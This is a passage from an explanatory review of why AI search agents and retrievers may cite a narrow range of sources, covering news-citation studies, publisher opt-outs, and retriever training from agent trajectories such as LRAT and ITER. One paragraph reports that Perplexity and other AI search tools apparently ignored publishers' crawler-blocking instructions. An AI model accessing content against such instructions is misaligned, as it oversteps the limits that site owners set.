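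Most of the change for individual readers came from the answers. Lee and colleagues counted a displayed answer as consumption and gave it the average topic mix of the articles it cited, so one answer could add several topics. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual concentration did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers could not tell how much of each answer people read.

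The experiment is strong evidence about topics, but it cannot show whether AI search narrows the range of publishers. Every article came from the *Post*, so the effective number of domains was 1 in both groups. Lee and colleagues point out that on a service with many publishers, topics could broaden while the choice of sources narrows.

### Other reasons for concentration

Search ranking is the most obvious alternative explanation for a narrow range of sources. An agent can only open pages that its search engine returns, and ordinary search already favours a few outlets. Yang found that models from the same provider cited very similar news sources, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different providers. A shared search index would produce this pattern, but so could shared training data or rewards.

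Publishers' decisions about access can matter even more. The BBC was the top source in Google AI Overviews, with 41% of links, but never appeared in Gemini, also a Google product. Tobitt explains that publishers can opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but at the time could not opt out of AI Overviews separately. The two products differ in other ways, but it is hard to see how evidence labels could explain so large a gap.

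City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers, such as the BBC, that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. But blocks do not always work. Perplexity often cited the BBC despite the BBC's instructions to its crawler not to access the site. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also found that several tools seemed to bypass such instructions, and that tools cited syndicated or copied versions of articles.

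The Guardian, which has an agreement with OpenAI, was the top source for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Licensing may favour some outlets, but an agreement with OpenAI cannot explain the Gemini result. The BBC was absent from both tools, which may have helped the Guardian in each.

Ownership is another commercial influence on which sites a platform cites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) analysed 17,211 citations from several platforms. To separate favouritism from general popularity, it compares how often a platform cites its parent company's sites with how often rival platforms cite the same sites.

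A model may also prefer some sources because of pretraining, when it learns from an enormous body of text before it is trained to search. It might add a familiar outlet's name to its queries or trust a familiar site more. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Wright and colleagues found that larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Both results concern answers, so they only suggest that a model's choice of sources might narrow in the same way.

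Prompts also affect the choice of sources. A question in Chinese tends to lead to Chinese pages, and a developer can instruct a product to prefer official or well-known sites. Outsiders usually cannot see those instructions. A new instruction could change the sources faster than retraining the model would.

Yang concludes that an observational study cannot separate these causes. User feedback may not correct the imbalance. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly associated with which answer people preferred.

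### The missing experiment

None of these studies, nor the training experiments with PaSa, Huang and colleagues' agent, Context-1, Harness-1 or EchoSpec, varied how complete the evidence labels were and then counted the domains an agent used. The claim that incomplete labels narrow an agent's range of sources therefore rests on the mathematics of the reward rather than on a direct test.

PaSa's comparison comes closest to answering this question, because crediting the crawler for papers missing from the gold list helped it find more of the valid ones. But every paper came from arXiv, and PaSa did not measure whether the additional papers came from a wider range of authors, journals or fields.

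A direct test would need a fixed collection with pages from many sites and several valid sources for each fact. Developers could train the same model three times, once with complete labels, once with labels from only one site, and once with the same number of labels removed at random. They could then compare the effective number of domains on new questions. Under the two-site model, removing labels by site should narrow the range much more than removing them at random. If both reductions had the same effect, the cause would have to be something other than consistent favouritism.

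The comparison would also have to include answer quality. An agent can raise its effective number of domains by citing unreliable websites, and a narrower range may be an improvement if the agent has stopped using them.

### Learning from what an agent opens

Labels can also affect the search engine's retriever, which ranks the documents before the agent sees them. *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories*, by Zhou, Dai and colleagues, presents LRAT, a method that trains a retriever on the behaviour of agents. It needs no gold evidence set, so it can credit a valid source that annotators missed, but it depends on which documents the agent chose to open.

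The researchers ran a 30-billion-parameter agent on 10,000 questions with four different retrievers and kept the 26,482 runs that ended in a correct answer. After each search, the agent saw the first 64 tokens of ten documents and could open any of them in full. LRAT turns this record into training data as follows:

- A document that the agent opened is a candidate positive example.
- A language model reads what the agent wrote after opening it, and discards the example if the document did not help.
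- Documents from the same search that the agent left unopened become negative examples.
- Positive examples count for more if the agent wrote a longer passage of reasoning after reading them.

The resulting retriever helped every agent in the comparison find more of the listed evidence on BrowseComp-Plus. With one of the two retrievers tested, the training agent's recall rose from 49.2% to 60.7% and its accuracy from 17.8% to 23.7%.

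Zhou and colleagues call the unopened documents "reliable negatives". Their main evidence is that when they shuffled the search results, the agent opened documents from all ten positions at similar rates. People click mostly on the top results, so they may never have noticed a page they didn't click. The agent seems to consider the whole list, so a document it didn't open is more likely to be one it rejected.

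This rules out one source of error, but an agent can also reject a valid document. If two pages establish the same fact, the agent has no reason to open both. It may also reject a page because the fact lies beyond the page's first 64 tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the unopened documents were relevant.

They also point to an ablation that used only the opened and unopened documents, without the language model's check or the weights. It raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for three agents, from 9.0% to 11.5%, 38.2% to 39.0% and 43.9% to 53.2%. The unopened documents were therefore good enough negatives for training to work overall. But the ablation added positives and negatives together, so it doesn't show how many of the negatives were valid sources.

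The check on opened documents also has limits. On BrowseComp-Plus, it kept 97.2% of the listed evidence that the agent had opened, but also 74.8% of the unlisted documents. Some of the unlisted documents it kept were probably valid sources missing from the list, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, while others may have been false positives. Again, only human judgments could show how many were of each kind.

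*ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that agents sometimes return to a document they had passed over. Of the 67,934 positive examples in its data, 18,138 (26.7%) were documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent opened only after a later one. The search tool displayed earlier results under a separate heading, which may have encouraged agents to go back to them. The figure doesn't measure the share of unopened documents that were valid, because it counts only those that the agent eventually opened.

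*ITER* therefore treats documents that the agent never opened as weak negatives, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for documents that the agent opened and found unhelpful. ITER's retriever beat LRAT in all 12 combinations of six agents and two benchmarks, but much of the gain came from giving the retriever more context. When both retrievers saw only the current query, ITER's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 45.3% and LRAT's was 43.7%, and the two tied on the other benchmark.

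*Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026), another method that learns from agents' searches, also treats documents an agent moved past as possibly relevant. It ranks them below the document where the agent stopped, rather than equating them with random pages.

### From the agent's habits to the retriever

An agent that has learned to prefer one site could pass that preference on through this kind of training. Suppose that the agent from the two-site model opens A in 92% of searches that return both sites and B in the other 8%. LRAT would label B as the negative in 92% of these cases. Considering only these two documents and giving all examples equal weight, the training loss is lowest when A's similarity score is higher than B's by

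$$0.02 \times \ln\frac{0.924}{0.076} \approx 0.05$$

where 0.02 is the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score.

The gap is small, but the retriever would then rank A above B every time. Even a 55% preference would produce the same order. This order does little harm while both pages remain among the ten results. If B drops out, the agent can no longer open it, so its later searches produce no positive examples for B.

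The retriever can learn such a preference only if it can distinguish the sites by their text, since it may not receive their addresses. This is plausible because an encyclopedia article, a news report and a government record differ in style. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) shows a related effect, in which retrievers learn from relevance labels to favour text written by language models.

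LRAT's published data cannot show a preference between websites, because all the training documents came from Wikipedia. The agent could only have preferred some Wikipedia pages or styles of passage to others. The retriever may still have learned to favour encyclopedic text. Its gains on the web pages in BrowseComp-Plus don't rule this out, because those gains were in finding listed evidence.

Repeated training could strengthen a preference for certain sites. Zhou and colleagues simulated a loop in which the agent searched, the retriever learned from those searches, and the agent used the updated retriever. Over five updates, both the agent's accuracy and the recall of listed evidence rose. They present this as a way to keep improving a search system from its own use, but they did not measure whether the range of sources changed. Accuracy could rise while the range narrowed if the favoured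 sites answered the test questions.

One part of ITER works against this narrowing. It gives its largest negative weight, 3, to relevant documents that the agent has already read, because they add nothing new. Without these negatives, the training agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 49.2% to 43.5%. Ranking these documents lower leaves more room for others, but the replacements may come from the same site. A developer who wants a wider range of sources would have to measure domains as well as documents, and could do so after each update of such a loop with almost no extra work.
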